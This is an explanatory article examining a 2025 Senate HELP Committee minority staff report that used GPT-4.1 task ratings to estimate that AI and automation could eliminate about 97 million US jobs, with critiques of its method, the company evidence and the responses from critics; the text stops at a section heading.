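# The 2025 Senate HELP Committee minority staff report on AI and job losses

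## What is the report, and what does it argue?

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), by the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, is a 25-page report on artificial intelligence and employment in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont released it on 6 October 2025. Its best-known claim is that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff reached this figure by having an OpenAI model rate the tasks that make up each occupation. The figure is part of a longer argument about who has gained from new technology since the 1970s and who will gain from AI.

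The Senate HELP Committee oversees health, education, labor and pensions. Each party on the committee has its own staff, and a minority staff report is the work of the party out of power. The committee does not adopt it, and it has no legal force. In October 2025 the chair was Bill Cassidy, a Republican from Louisiana. Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, was the ranking member, meaning the senior senator on the minority side. The Senate HELP Committee's membership page listed twelve Republicans and eleven minority members that November. Sanders had chaired the committee in the previous Congress. In March 2024 he presided over a hearing on a 32-hour work week, the Senate HELP Committee's *Workers Should Benefit from New Technology and Increased Productivity* (2024), so the report continues a campaign he was already running.

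### The release and the hearing

Axios first reported the findings in an exclusive, *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*. The article included the usual Republican reply that the country should lead the world in AI and that heavy regulation could give China an advantage. The same day, Sanders made his case to Fox News readers in *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires* (Sanders, 2025). He asked why Elon Musk, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and robotics. He doubted that their aim was to raise living standards and thought they expected the investment to "increase their wealth and power exponentially."

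Three days later, on 9 October, the committee held a hearing entitled "AI's Potential to Support Patients, Workers, Children, and Families." Much of Cassidy's opening speech, published by the committee as *Chair Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on AI's Impact on American Families*, dealt with medicine and with chatbots that had harmed children. He also expected AI to disrupt employment. He said some jobs might be lost, but many people predict that AI will create even more, and Americans would need training for them. According to MeriTalk (2025), a government technology news site, Sanders replied that past technological revolutions had often created more jobs than they destroyed, but that many people who know the subject better than he does think this one is different.

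Five witnesses testified, according to the list jgalvan (2025) posted for the Association for Career and Technical Education, and two of them argued labor's side. In *Statement by Juliet Schor*, Schor (2025), a sociologist at Boston College, was more cautious about job losses than the report's title. She wrote of the effect on employment: "We really do not know and will not for some time." She still wanted Congress to prepare for mass unemployment, because economists had lost confidence that new technology creates jobs for the people it displaces. She was much surer about distribution, arguing that most companies can adopt AI without consulting their workers or sharing the gains with them.

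At the hearing, Carlos Aramayo, who leads a hospitality union in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, described hotels eliminating front desk and switchboard jobs, and a Boston ballpark where "grab-and-go" checkouts had replaced beer sellers who could earn over $500 in tips at one game. Aramayo (2025), in *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*, called these "so-so" technologies, the economist Daron Acemoglu's term for technologies good enough to replace a worker but not to raise productivity. These examples differ a little from the report's concern. The staff worry that AI will create great wealth and that owners will keep it, but in Aramayo's examples workers lose their jobs and there may be little new wealth to share. A third witness, the consultant Harriet Pearson, thought AI could also create jobs nobody has heard of yet, with effects that vary by industry and region.

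### "Oligarchs" and "war"

The report uses "oligarchs" in its title, but in the body the staff mostly write of billionaires and "the very wealthiest people in the world." Sanders applied the label to specific people in his office's press release, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, where he spoke of a "handful of oligarchs who have rigged our economy for decades" and named Musk, Ellison, Zuckerberg and Bezos. The factual basis for the label is concentrated ownership. By the staff's count, the eight richest Americans hold more than $2 trillion, more than the bottom 59% of the population combined, and each of the eight heads or owns a large part of a company at the center of the AI boom.

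The staff use "war" to describe both the half century since 1973, when they say pay stagnated and unions shrank, and the "new war on workers" that AI makes possible. The word implies intent, but the evidence for intent is weaker than the evidence for unequal outcomes. The evidence for intent is Sanders's own reading of the billionaires' motives and what some companies have said when selling their products.

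### Who gained after 1973

The staff open the report with a chart of changes since 1973. By their figures, productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's weekly wage, adjusted for inflation, has fallen by nearly $30. They conclude that the gains went "almost exclusively to those at the top."

The bluntest attack on the chart came in ITIF's *Bernie Sanders' Worker Dystopia*. ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank that welcomes automation. It objected that the staff had set total profits beside average wages. The objection is correct, and it matters a good deal. Total profits rise when the economy adds companies and workers, even if profit per worker stands still, whereas an average wage does not rise just because more people have jobs. US payrolls roughly doubled over the period, from about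 77 million jobs to about 159 million. Spread over twice as many workers, a 370% rise in profits comes to somewhat under 130% per worker, which is less than the rise in productivity. (This assumes that the staff adjusted profits for inflation. They do not say so, but in current dollars profits have grown more than twentyfold since 1973, so they must have.)

ITIF's replacement figure is no better. ITIF says total wages grew 649% between 1982 and 2025, more than profits did. But it does not say that it adjusted the 649% for inflation, and it almost certainly did not. A real increase that large would require growth of about 4.8% a year for 43 years, and the whole economy grew by less than 3% a year. Consumer prices somewhat more than tripled over that period, so the real increase in total wages was roughly 125%. The 649% figure, in current dollars from 1982, is not comparable with the 370% figure,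 which is in real dollars from 1973.

ITIF made a better argument in the next sentence, where it said that domestic corporate profit rates were about the same in the late 2010s as in the 1970s. Because this comparison uses rates, it doesn't need to be adjusted for inflation or the size of the workforce, but it leaves out the 2020s.

The chart's comparison of productivity and pay is sounder than its line for profits, since neither productivity nor pay grows merely because the country has more workers. ITIF denied that there is any gap between the two once economists use the right methods, and cited the Congressional Budget Office and a book of its own. Schor told the committee the opposite. The size of the gap depends a lot on how pay is measured. The staff used weekly earnings of production and nonsupervisory employees, which exclude managers' pay and employers' spending on health insurance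 and pensions. Weekly earnings also fall when people work fewer hours, and Schor noted a small drop in average weekly hours since about 1970. These choices all tend to widen the gap. The staff therefore have some support for the claim that ordinary pay lagged behind productivity, but their line for profits exaggerates how much of the money went to profits.

As further evidence, the staff cite figures that put the pay of chief executives at more than 330 times that of their average worker since 2020, up from about 27 times in the 1970s. They also cite a RAND Corporation estimate that the bottom 90% would have earned $79 trillion more after 1975 had the distribution of income stayed as it was. (The staff call this redistributed "wealth," though it is a measure of income.) They note that union membership fell from more than 34% of workers in 1945 to 9% in 2024. To link the trend to automation,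 they cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who attributed 50% to 70% of the change in the US wage structure over four decades to the relative wage losses of groups doing routine work in fast-automating industries. This last finding supports the argument about AI better than the opening chart does, because it concerns the effect of automation itself on wages.

### "Artificial labor" and the company evidence

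In the second step of their argument, the staff say companies are turning AI and automation into a workforce they can buy, which the report calls "artificial labor." Sanders attributed the phrase to the oligarchs in the press release, but it doesn't appear in any of the company statements the staff quote. The closest is "digital labor," from the software firm Salesforce. In the past, the staff argue, workers who lost a job could move to a different kind of work, but that won't be possible if AI can do the new work too. In their example, a factory worker cannot learn to code for a living if AI also takes the coding job.

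ITIF found the term "artificial labor" strange and asked whether it would also cover a tractor. It also disputed where the savings would go, arguing that competition forces companies to pass them on through lower prices or higher wages. The staff do not really answer this argument, relying instead on the record since 1973 and on what companies are saying and doing now.

For the latter they reviewed investor transcripts and corporate filings, then set statements about AI from seven large employers beside those companies' job cuts, profits and executive pay. The report's argument relies heavily on this comparison. The last column below shows which companies predicted a smaller workforce and which only talked about AI.

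| Company | Statement about AI or automation | Job cuts listed beside it | Did it forecast fewer workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AI will reduce the total corporate workforce in the next few years | 27,000 since 2022 | Yes |
| JPMorgan Chase | Operations headcount will fall about 10% over five years or so | 1,000 planned in February 2025 | Yes, in operations |
| UPS | Automation helped deliver the same volume in three million fewer hours | 20,000 planned for 2025 | No, but it reported saving labor |
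| Walmart | Automation handles over half of fulfillment center volume; AI will change every job | 70,000 over five years | No |
| UnitedHealth | AI will direct over half of calls "to the best resource" | Buyouts meant to cut at least 30,000 | No |
| Meta | Strong business allows heavy investment in AI | 21,000 since 2022; 3,600 planned for 2025 | No |
| Microsoft | It is investing in AI across the company | 10,000 in 2023; over 15,000 in 2025 | No |

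JPMorgan's statement is the best evidence of the seven. An executive told investors that the operations team would shrink while the business grew by more than 25%, and named AI tools as part of the reason. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was nearly as direct in a June 2025 message to employees, though he added that more people would do other types of jobs and that the net effect was hard to know. UnitedHealth's statement is much weaker than the committee staff make it look. In their summary, they quote only the company's words that AI "will direct over half of our calls", but the full sentence is about routing calls, and a routed call may still go to a person.

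The press release said Amazon, Walmart, UnitedHealth and JPMorgan were "openly telling investors" that AI would let them slash payrolls, but JPMorgan is the only one of the four that the report shows telling investors this.

The dates of the cuts are another problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) places Amazon's 27,000 cuts in 2023, about two years before Jassy's forecast. The staff cite a February 2023 article for Meta's 21,000 cuts, and they themselves date 10,000 of Microsoft's cuts to 2023. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. It is hard to believe that chatbots were already doing the work of the people who left, though AI spending may have squeezed payroll budgets at these companies. The cuts in the table add up to nearly 200,000, while the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 17,375 US job cuts attributed to AI at all employers in the first nine months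 of 2025, according to MeriTalk. The gap is large, though the periods differ and employers' stated reasons are imperfect evidence.

The reasons companies give for layoffs can mislead in either direction. Schor warned at the hearing that AI may serve as a "fairly socially acceptable reason for laying off workers." On 28 October, for example, Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, and its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, brought up the transformative power of AI in the announcement. Two days later, CEO Andy Jassy gave a different explanation, as Invezz (2025) pointed out. He said the cuts were not really AI-driven, "not right now, at least" (Axios, *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI*, 2025), and attributed them to culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs*, 2025). When Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January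 2026, Galetti did not mention AI in her letter (CRN, *Amazon Layoffs*).

Other employers also had ordinary business reasons for cutting jobs. UPS planned to cut 30,000 more jobs in 2026 as it wound down its work for Amazon, previously its largest customer, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon to Eliminate 16,000 More Jobs* (2026). In *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*, Del Rey (2025) called it "likely an oversimplification" to blame the cuts at Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and UPS mostly on AI.

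The sales pitches are more straightforward. Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, presented rising driver wages to investors as part of "the problem." Its competitor Aurora promised to reduce customers' driver costs by roughly 24% to 40% and listed "no workers compensation" among the advantages. Artisan, which sells AI agents, put up billboards in San Francisco telling companies to "stop hiring humans." These companies plainly want to sell a substitute for employees, but their pitches don't show how many customers will buy the products or whether the products work well enough to replace anyone.

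### The letter to Bezos

Later that month, The New York Times reported on Amazon's internal automation plans, in an article reproduced in a City University of New York blog post by apicciano, *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*. Amazon's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Executives had also told the board that they hoped to keep the US workforce from growing while sales volume doubled by 2033, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires.

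On 28 October 2025 Sanders wrote to Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, to ask what help Amazon would give "the many hundreds of thousands of workers you will be replacing" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2025). He asked whether they would get severance, health coverage and a secure retirement. He also asked who would have the income to buy large companies' products if those companies replaced tens of millions of people.

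The questions treat avoided hiring as displacement. Someone Amazon never hires has no job there to lose and no claim to severance, though they may well be worse off. The headlines added to the confusion. The article headlined *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) described a plan to avoid hiring. But Sanders was not entirely wrong, because the Times also described a warehouse near Atlanta with about 4,000 workers that might need as many as 1,200 fewer after Amazon installed robots. Amazon planned to shrink the staff there through attrition rather than layoffs.

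Amazon had no immediate response to the letter, Bensinger reported for Reuters in *US Senator Sanders challenges Bezos, Amazon on automation's job impacts*. The company had already disputed the Times article. In The Independent's *Amazon 'plans to replace more than half a million workers with robots'*, a spokeswoman said that the documents reflected "the perspective of just one team" and not Amazon's overall hiring strategy, and that the company was hiring for 250,000 holiday positions. Her statement responds to the charge about the plan but not to any of Sanders's questions about support for workers. In March 2026 Sanders (2026) raised much the same questions in a letter to Cassidy and asked for a hearing with Bezos. He mentioned no reply to his first letter. The new letter was prompted by a report that Bezos was raising $100 billion to buy factories and automate them.

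### The case against the Trump administration

Third, the staff argue that President Donald Trump is making matters worse through his personnel choices and deregulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House "czar" for AI, and Michael Kratsios went from the AI company Scale AI to the White House science office. A former Salesforce executive was running the General Services Administration when it signed a government-wide contract with Salesforce. Trump also rescinded the previous administration's executive order on AI safety, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed withholding AI-related funds from states with "burdensome" AI rules. Earlier that month, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill.

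That bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, matters most to the report's argument because it lowers the after-tax cost of machines by expanding the tax breaks that let companies write off investments quickly. The expansion costs about $360 billion over ten years, and the staff say it subsidizes automation. ITIF disagrees that the tax code favors machines, since companies could always deduct wages in the first year but generally could not do the same with equipment until the act.

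The staff also describe the firing of tens of thousands of federal workers as a precedent for private employers. Officials connected some of these cuts to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, told a House committee that AI and better computer systems would keep the IRS running after it lost 11% of its workforce. But the staff cite only one newspaper article to support the claim that companies are copying the government, and that article is about the harsher way bosses now talk to employees.

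Finally, the staff argue that workers cannot enforce their right to bargain over how employers use AI because Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to organize. They consider the firing illegal. Aramayo's testimony suggests why this could matter. Since 2018 his union has won contract language on new technology covering over two-thirds of its members, and in several cases it had to strike or threaten to strike to get it.

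### A political choice

The staff conclude that "there is nothing inevitable about the impact of technology on our society." They argue that corporate executives are making the choices now and that Congress could make different ones, such as a robot tax and a 32-hour week. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, observed that Sanders's complaints about pay and inequality and most of his remedies were not new. ITIF called the analysis a setup for an agenda he already had.

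Sanders already had this agenda, as the 2024 hearing shows, but that is no argument against it. ITIF came closer to the real disagreement when it asked whether workers should be protected from automation at all. It answered no, arguing that society also includes children, retirees and customers, who gain when goods get cheaper, and that workers who lose their jobs deserve retraining and support. Sanders's staff want workers to have a say, and a share of the proceeds, before they lose their jobs.

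## How did the staff get from ChatGPT to 97 million jobs?

The 97 million figure is the sum of separate estimates for several hundred occupations. To produce them, the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff had GPT-4.1, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, rate 15,638 tasks that American workers do. The staff then calculated job losses from those ratings. They titled their table of results "ChatGPT's prediction" of the largest job losses, which gives the model too much credit, since by their own description GPT-4.1 only assessed what technology could do, one task at a time.

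### From tasks to jobs

The tasks came from O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations, which lists the tasks in each occupation. One task for a gambling cage worker, for example, is cashing checks for patrons. The staff began with 867 occupations and had task lists for 774 of them. They had 11,905 core tasks and 3,733 that O*NET labels supplemental, meaning they matter less to the job.

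GPT-4.1 had to put each task in one of four classes, according to what AI technology could do in the next ten years:

- It could not automate the task.
- It could automate the task with a human in the loop, meaning that a person stays involved, for instance to check the result.
- It could partially automate the task.
- It could fully automate the task.

The staff defined AI technology broadly. It included language models and other machine learning, but also "automated machines" and any combination of these.

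Next, the staff combined the ratings for each occupation into an automation score, counting core tasks double. If *r* is the number assigned to a task's class, the usual way to write this is:

automation score = (2 × sum of *r* over core tasks + sum of *r* over supplemental tasks) ÷ (2 × number of core tasks + number of supplemental tasks)

The staff converted each occupation's score into a percentage of employees displaced, then multiplied that by the number of people the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in the occupation in 2023. The results added up to 97 million jobs. The staff did not subtract anything for new jobs.

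The steps the staff describe don't account for how long a task takes, so a core task that takes five minutes a day counts as much as one that takes a whole afternoon.

### The rubric in *GPTs are GPTs*

The staff built on *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, a team led by OpenAI researchers. The team scored tasks by whether a large language model could speed them up. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) says these scores have become "an empirical foundation of the future-of-work debate."

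Their rubric sorts tasks by how much time a language model could save. A task is directly exposed (E1) if a worker with access to something like ChatGPT could finish it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. It is E2 if the model alone would not save that much time but extra software built on it could. Otherwise it is E0, not exposed. Raters labeled tasks that needed image capabilities E3, which the researchers later merged with E2. Raters had to choose E0 if a task required a hand or walking, or if they were in doubt.

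Eloundou and colleagues turned the labels into three measures for each occupation. The lowest counts only E1 tasks, the highest counts E1 and E2 tasks equally, and their main measure gives E2 tasks half weight because someone still has to build the software. An occupation with 20% of its tasks in E1 and 40% in E2 would score 20% on the lowest measure, 60% on the highest and 40% on the main one. When GPT-4 did the rating, the averages across occupations were 14%, 55% and 34%, respectively. Core tasks counted double here too, and the staff kept that rule.

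None of these percentages is a share of jobs lost. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects," and they warned that a large time saving does not necessarily mean that technology can do the whole task. The 2024 journal version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimates in its abstract that language models with simple interfaces could affect more than half the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs, and that this share rises to just over 46% with current and likely future software. The Senate staff quoted only the 46% figure, but said that it depended on future developments.

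### What the staff changed

The most obvious change is the ten-year horizon. Eloundou and colleagues told their raters that the technology worked with text, handled up to 2,000 words of context and didn't know about the past year. Raters could also imagine extra software, but they started from these specified capabilities. GPT-4.1 had to judge what technology would be able to do by about 2035. Its ratings therefore combine a judgment of how hard a task is to automate with one of how fast technology will improve, and the two can't be separated afterward.

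The staff also widened the question from language models to automation in general, which brought in physical work that the earlier rubric mostly excluded. Eloundou and colleagues listed 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, including dishwashers, short-order cooks and stonemasons. The wider scope is reasonable, since robots can replace workers just as chatbots can. But because the staff asked about all automation at once, nobody can tell how much of the 97 million comes from AI and how much from machinery. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) avoided this problem by asking GPT-4o two questions about 19,200 O*NET tasks, one on robots, machines and software and one on AI. This also allowed the automation ratings to be compared with older measures, such as how routine an occupation's tasks are.

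The biggest change was from counting tasks to counting jobs. An exposure score of 50% means technology could speed up half of an occupation's tasks. The staff treated their score as the percentage of employees who would lose their jobs, but an employer could instead keep the same people and have them do more.

Finally, the staff do not appear to have checked the ratings against human judgment. Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 apply the rubric, and treated the human ratings as their primary results. On their main measure, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 66% of the time. When they gave GPT-4 a slightly different prompt, the average score across occupations fell from 0.33 to 0.26. If a change of wording lowered the Senate staff's scores by the same proportion, and the estimated job losses fell in line with them, the 97 million total would drop by about 20 million. Equitable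 Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* points out that scores also vary a lot with the AI model that does the rating.

### What the staff did not publish

The report omits the prompt, the number assigned to each class, the formula that converts scores into displaced employees, and the results for occupations outside the top 20. The press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders directs readers only to the report, and the staff do not appear to have released any of this material since.

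Other researchers do publish these details. Eloundou and colleagues printed their whole rubric, with examples. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) sorts tasks into four levels and defines each one. At level 1, for example, technology may help but "does not materially reduce human labor input." At level 3, machines can take over a large share of the task's core. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) uses five-tier GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues and lists the tier values as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

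The Senate staff named their classes without defining them, and the two in the middle, "human in the loop" and "partial," are hard to tell apart. Their order in the list suggests that "human in the loop" means less automation. But software that writes every invoice for a clerk to approve does more of the work than software that writes half of them.

An invented example shows how much the missing numbers matter. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 employees and nine tasks, which the model rates like this:

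| Class | Core tasks (count double) | Supplemental tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Not automatable | 1 | 1 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 0 |
| Partially automatable | 2 | 1 |
| Fully automatable | 1 | 1 |

The six core tasks have a combined weight of 12 and the three supplemental tasks a weight of 3, for a total of 15. If the four classes count as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the core tasks contribute 6 and the supplemental tasks about 1.67. The score is 7.67 ÷ 15, or about 51%. If that is also the percentage of employees displaced, 51,000 people lose their jobs.

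The same ratings from the model give different job losses under other assumptions. If only full automation eliminates work, one core task and one supplemental task count, so the score is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%, and 20,000 people lose their jobs. If any degree of automation counts in full, the score is 12 ÷ 15, or 80%, and 80,000 people lose their jobs.

The staff's figure for fast food and counter workers, 89%, offers a small clue about the real scale. If the classes count as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the score converts directly into jobs, an occupation can reach 89% only if fully automatable tasks make up at least two-thirds of the weight. So either GPT-4.1 rated most of the work at a fast food counter as fully automatable, or the staff gave partial automation more credit than these values do. It is impossible to know which without the actual class values.

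### The occupations in the table

The staff published results for the 20 occupations with the largest losses, 15 of which appear below. The last column, which is not in the staff's table, shows the number of workers each row implies (jobs lost divided by the percentage lost).

| Occupation | Jobs lost | Share lost | Implied workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 3,310,372 | 89% | 3.7 million |
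| Customer service representatives | 2,462,167 | 83% | 3.0 million |
| Hand laborers and freight, stock and material movers | 2,441,400 | 81% | 3.0 million |
| Retail salespersons | 2,372,957 | 62% | 3.8 million |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2,170,227 | 76% | 2.9 million |
| Cashiers | 1,975,457 | 59% | 3.3 million |
| General office clerks | 1,736,306 | 66% | 2.6 million |
| General and operations managers | 1,721,971 | 47% | 3.7 million |
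| Secretaries and administrative assistants (most types) | 1,580,658 | 80% | 2.0 million |
| Home health aides | 1,574,601 | 40% | 3.9 million |
| Registered nurses | 1,309,563 | 40% | 3.3 million |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 1,031,940 | 47% | 2.2 million |
| Accountants and auditors | 992,214 | 64% | 1.6 million |
| Personal care aides | 973,098 | 25% | 3.9 million |
| Software developers | 920,265 | 54% | 1.7 million |

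The table lists occupations, and an accountant may work for a hospital or a trucking company, so it can't show which industries would lose the most jobs. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* reported that the staff had asked ChatGPT about "certain industries" and called the 20 occupations the "workforces" that AI would affect most. But the staff ranked occupations by the number of jobs lost, so personal care aides made the list with a 25% loss because there are so many of them, while a small occupation that lost every job would not appear.

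The 20 rows add up to about 32.3 million jobs, a third of the total. The other 65 million or so are in roughly 750 occupations whose results the staff did not publish.

Nearly half of the losses in the table, about 15 million, are in nine mostly physical occupations, such as stockers, janitors, waiters and truck drivers. *GPTs are GPTs*, by contrast, found that better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed and that manual work was hardly exposed at all. The results differ at least partly because the staff chose to include machines. Many of these jobs would be lost only if companies bought robots or self-driving trucks, but a reader who knows only that "ChatGPT" predicted the losses could easily imagine chatbots replacing office workers.

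The table also seems to count some workers twice. The rows for home health aides and personal care aides each imply about 3.9 million workers, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a single employment figure for the two occupations combined, which was just under 4 million in 2023. It looks as though the staff applied each occupation's percentage to the whole group. If so, the total of 97 million is too high by between 1 million and 1.6 million jobs (less than 2%), depending on how many of the workers belong to each occupation. Other occupations that share an employment figure may have the same problem, but checking them would require the full results.

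The omissions, by contrast, lower the total. The 93 occupations without task lists add nothing to it. The staff say in a footnote that they excluded some military and creative jobs, but they don't say which ones or why. Human raters in the study by Eloundou and colleagues put writers and authors among the most exposed occupations, so including more creative jobs would probably have raised the figure.

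### More than half of all jobs

The staff do not express the 97 million as a share of employment. It is about 58% of the roughly 168 million jobs the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in 2023, including the self-employed. It is 64% of the roughly 152 million jobs in the bureau's survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed. The staff appear to have used the broader count. Their table implies about 2.2 million truck drivers, which fits that count, while the employer survey found just over 2 million.

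Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, objected that the staff had not put the 97 million in context. He used a round figure of 170 million workers, of which 97 million is 57%. Whichever count is used, the staff's calculation implies that more than half of the country's jobs would disappear within ten years.

### The caveat and the headline

The staff were open about the uncertainty. Directly after the table they wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen," and they called their work a "basic analysis" with all the limitations of ChatGPT. They presented the result as "one potential future," in which corporations decide to push ahead aggressively with artificial labor. They included this caveat in both the executive summary and the results.

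The caveat also explains what the number means, perhaps better than the method section does. The staff asked GPT-4.1 what technology could do, and their description of the method doesn't cover what companies would choose to do or what it would cost them. To turn the answers into lost jobs, the staff had to assume that employers would use the technology to cut jobs wherever they could. The 97 million figure depends on that assumption as much as on the model's ratings.

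Little of this reached the public. In the report's subtitle, the staff wrote that AI and automation "could destroy" almost 100 million American jobs within ten years. "Could" is accurate, but the method doesn't support a word as strong as "destroy." The press release mentioned a "ChatGPT-based model" but left out the caveat, and it gave the figure as "up to" 97 million jobs, which implies a maximum. In remarks from the day of the release, published by Common Dreams, Sanders listed the losses for nurses, truck drivers and others, then said, "I am afraid it may be an underestimate." In The Hill, the claim was that AI and automation "will," not "could," take over the jobs of some 3.3 million fast food and counter workers within ten years.

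## Is 97 million a credible forecast of lost jobs?

The 97 million figure is not a credible forecast. A different model could have produced a very different total, the staff counted work that machines could do as lost jobs, and employment data so far show no losses near that scale. Critics were right about much of this, though some of their arguments were equally loose.

### Different models, different answers

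Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested how much the choice of model matters. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* and the same Labor Department task descriptions, varying only the model. Average exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, and agreement between models on task labels was as low as 57%. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a summary from Yin's university, Northwestern, adds that one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51% that way. Accountants, who lose 64% of their jobs in the Senate table, ranked as highly exposed according to Claude 4.5 but much lower according to Gemini 2.5.

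The choice of model also changed what economists would conclude from the scores. Using one model's ratings, Yin and colleagues found that more exposed counties had lost employment, but with another model's ratings the estimate became slightly positive and was no longer statistically significant.

They also called the approach circular because it uses AI to measure what AI can do. This criticism applies more to the office tasks in the Senate estimate than to the physical ones, because GPT-4.1 was not rating its own abilities when it rated a warehouse robot. However, it was not a specialist source on robots either.

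Yin and colleagues tested exposure to language models, while the staff asked what all technology could do within ten years, so the study's range is not a margin of error for the 97 million. The staff's question probably leaves more room for disagreement because it also requires a guess about the next decade.

Rankings of jobs seem more reliable than the scores themselves. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compared nine AI raters and found that the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the rater. Its analysis therefore uses only each job's rank. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) likewise sorted occupations into broad groups by relative exposure. According to TechInformed, the 206 occupations in the BLS's top group include customer service representatives, who are also near the top of the Senate table. So the staff's ordering of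 occupations may be roughly right even if the total that made headlines is not.

A more precise question can also reduce the disagreement. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, asked three newer models how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a graded result. The models scored each task on eight separate criteria. Their occupation scores correlated at about 0.97, with averages of 29, 29 and 33 out of 100. This agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Mouchel (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, found that ratings based on outside evidence reflected current AI capabilities better than ratings a model gave without it. The Senate staff don't mention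 giving GPT-4.1 any such evidence.

GPT-4.1 is also far behind the models of late 2026, which could make its ratings too low for some jobs and too high for others. It may have rated programming too low because its training data contained no examples of an AI agent finishing a large software project, and kitchen work too high because it overestimated robots. Newer models do not reliably give higher scores. The three that Yin and colleagues compared all came out in 2025, and their average scores still differed by a factor of 3.6.

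Yin still sees exposure scores as a sign of where AI is advancing fastest. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), she asked researchers to publish a range of estimates from several methods instead of one number. The Senate staff could easily have done this by running their prompt through two or three other models.

### Tasks, jobs and demand

James Pethokoukis, an economics writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized how the staff estimated job losses from tasks in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic* (2025). He took the staff to mean that if machines could do 60% to 70% of a job's tasks, 60% to 70% of the workers would lose their jobs. He admitted that he might have misread them, but his reading fits their description. He objected that automation more often changes a job than eliminates it.

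Whether a job survives depends partly on how much more people buy when the work gets cheaper. Suppose technology took over 64% of accountants' work. Each accountant could then serve nearly three times as many clients (1 ÷ 0.36 is about 2.8), so demand for accounting would have to nearly triple to keep the same number of accountants employed. For nurses, at 40%, demand would have to rise by two-thirds. For fast food workers, at 89%, it would have to reach about nine times its current level, and people won't eat that much more fast food. If the ratings are right, Pethokoukis's objection could hold for many nursing jobs but few fast food jobs.

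ITIF argued more broadly that when people save money on hamburgers, they spend it on something else, such as personal trainers, which creates jobs. It accused the staff of the "lump-of-labor fallacy," the mistaken belief that the amount of work to do is fixed. The historical record mostly supports ITIF. The staff cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo finding that automation destroyed work faster than new kinds of work appeared between 1987 and 2016, but US payrolls still grew from about 102 million to about 144 million in that period. Automation may have held down wages, as the same researchers argue, without reducing the number of jobs.

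The staff reply that AI could take the new jobs too, and could even be used to build more artificial labor. Steidler overlooked this passage in *Senator Sanders' Doom Campaign on AI and Jobs*, complaining that the staff had not addressed new roles at all. The reply is the best argument that this time is different, but it holds only if machines can do nearly any new work as well and as cheaply as people. GPT-4.1's ratings don't go that far. They put personal care aides at only 25%, so if people spent their savings on care, most of that work would still need a human.

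### How much turnover is normal?

Rinehart, also at AEI, wrote that 100 million lost jobs would be at most about 20% of normal turnover over a decade, since 4 to 6 million jobs are lost in a typical month, or 480 to 720 million in ten years. But those monthly figures are separations, which count everyone who leaves a job for any reason, while the staff's 97 million are jobs that would disappear. In 2025 about three in five separations were people quitting, often for a better job, and the employer usually hired a replacement.

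Pethokoukis used a better comparison, the nearly 2 million jobs that employers eliminate each month, usually while creating more. That makes about 240 million over ten years, so the staff's figure would be 40% of the normal amount instead of 20%. The figure is larger still when compared with the share of US workers who lose their jobs each year through downsizing or closures, which ITIF put at about 6%. The staff's 97 million is 58% of all jobs, or nearly 6% a year. If those losses came on top of the usual ones, the rate of job loss would roughly double for a decade.

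### The 47% precedent

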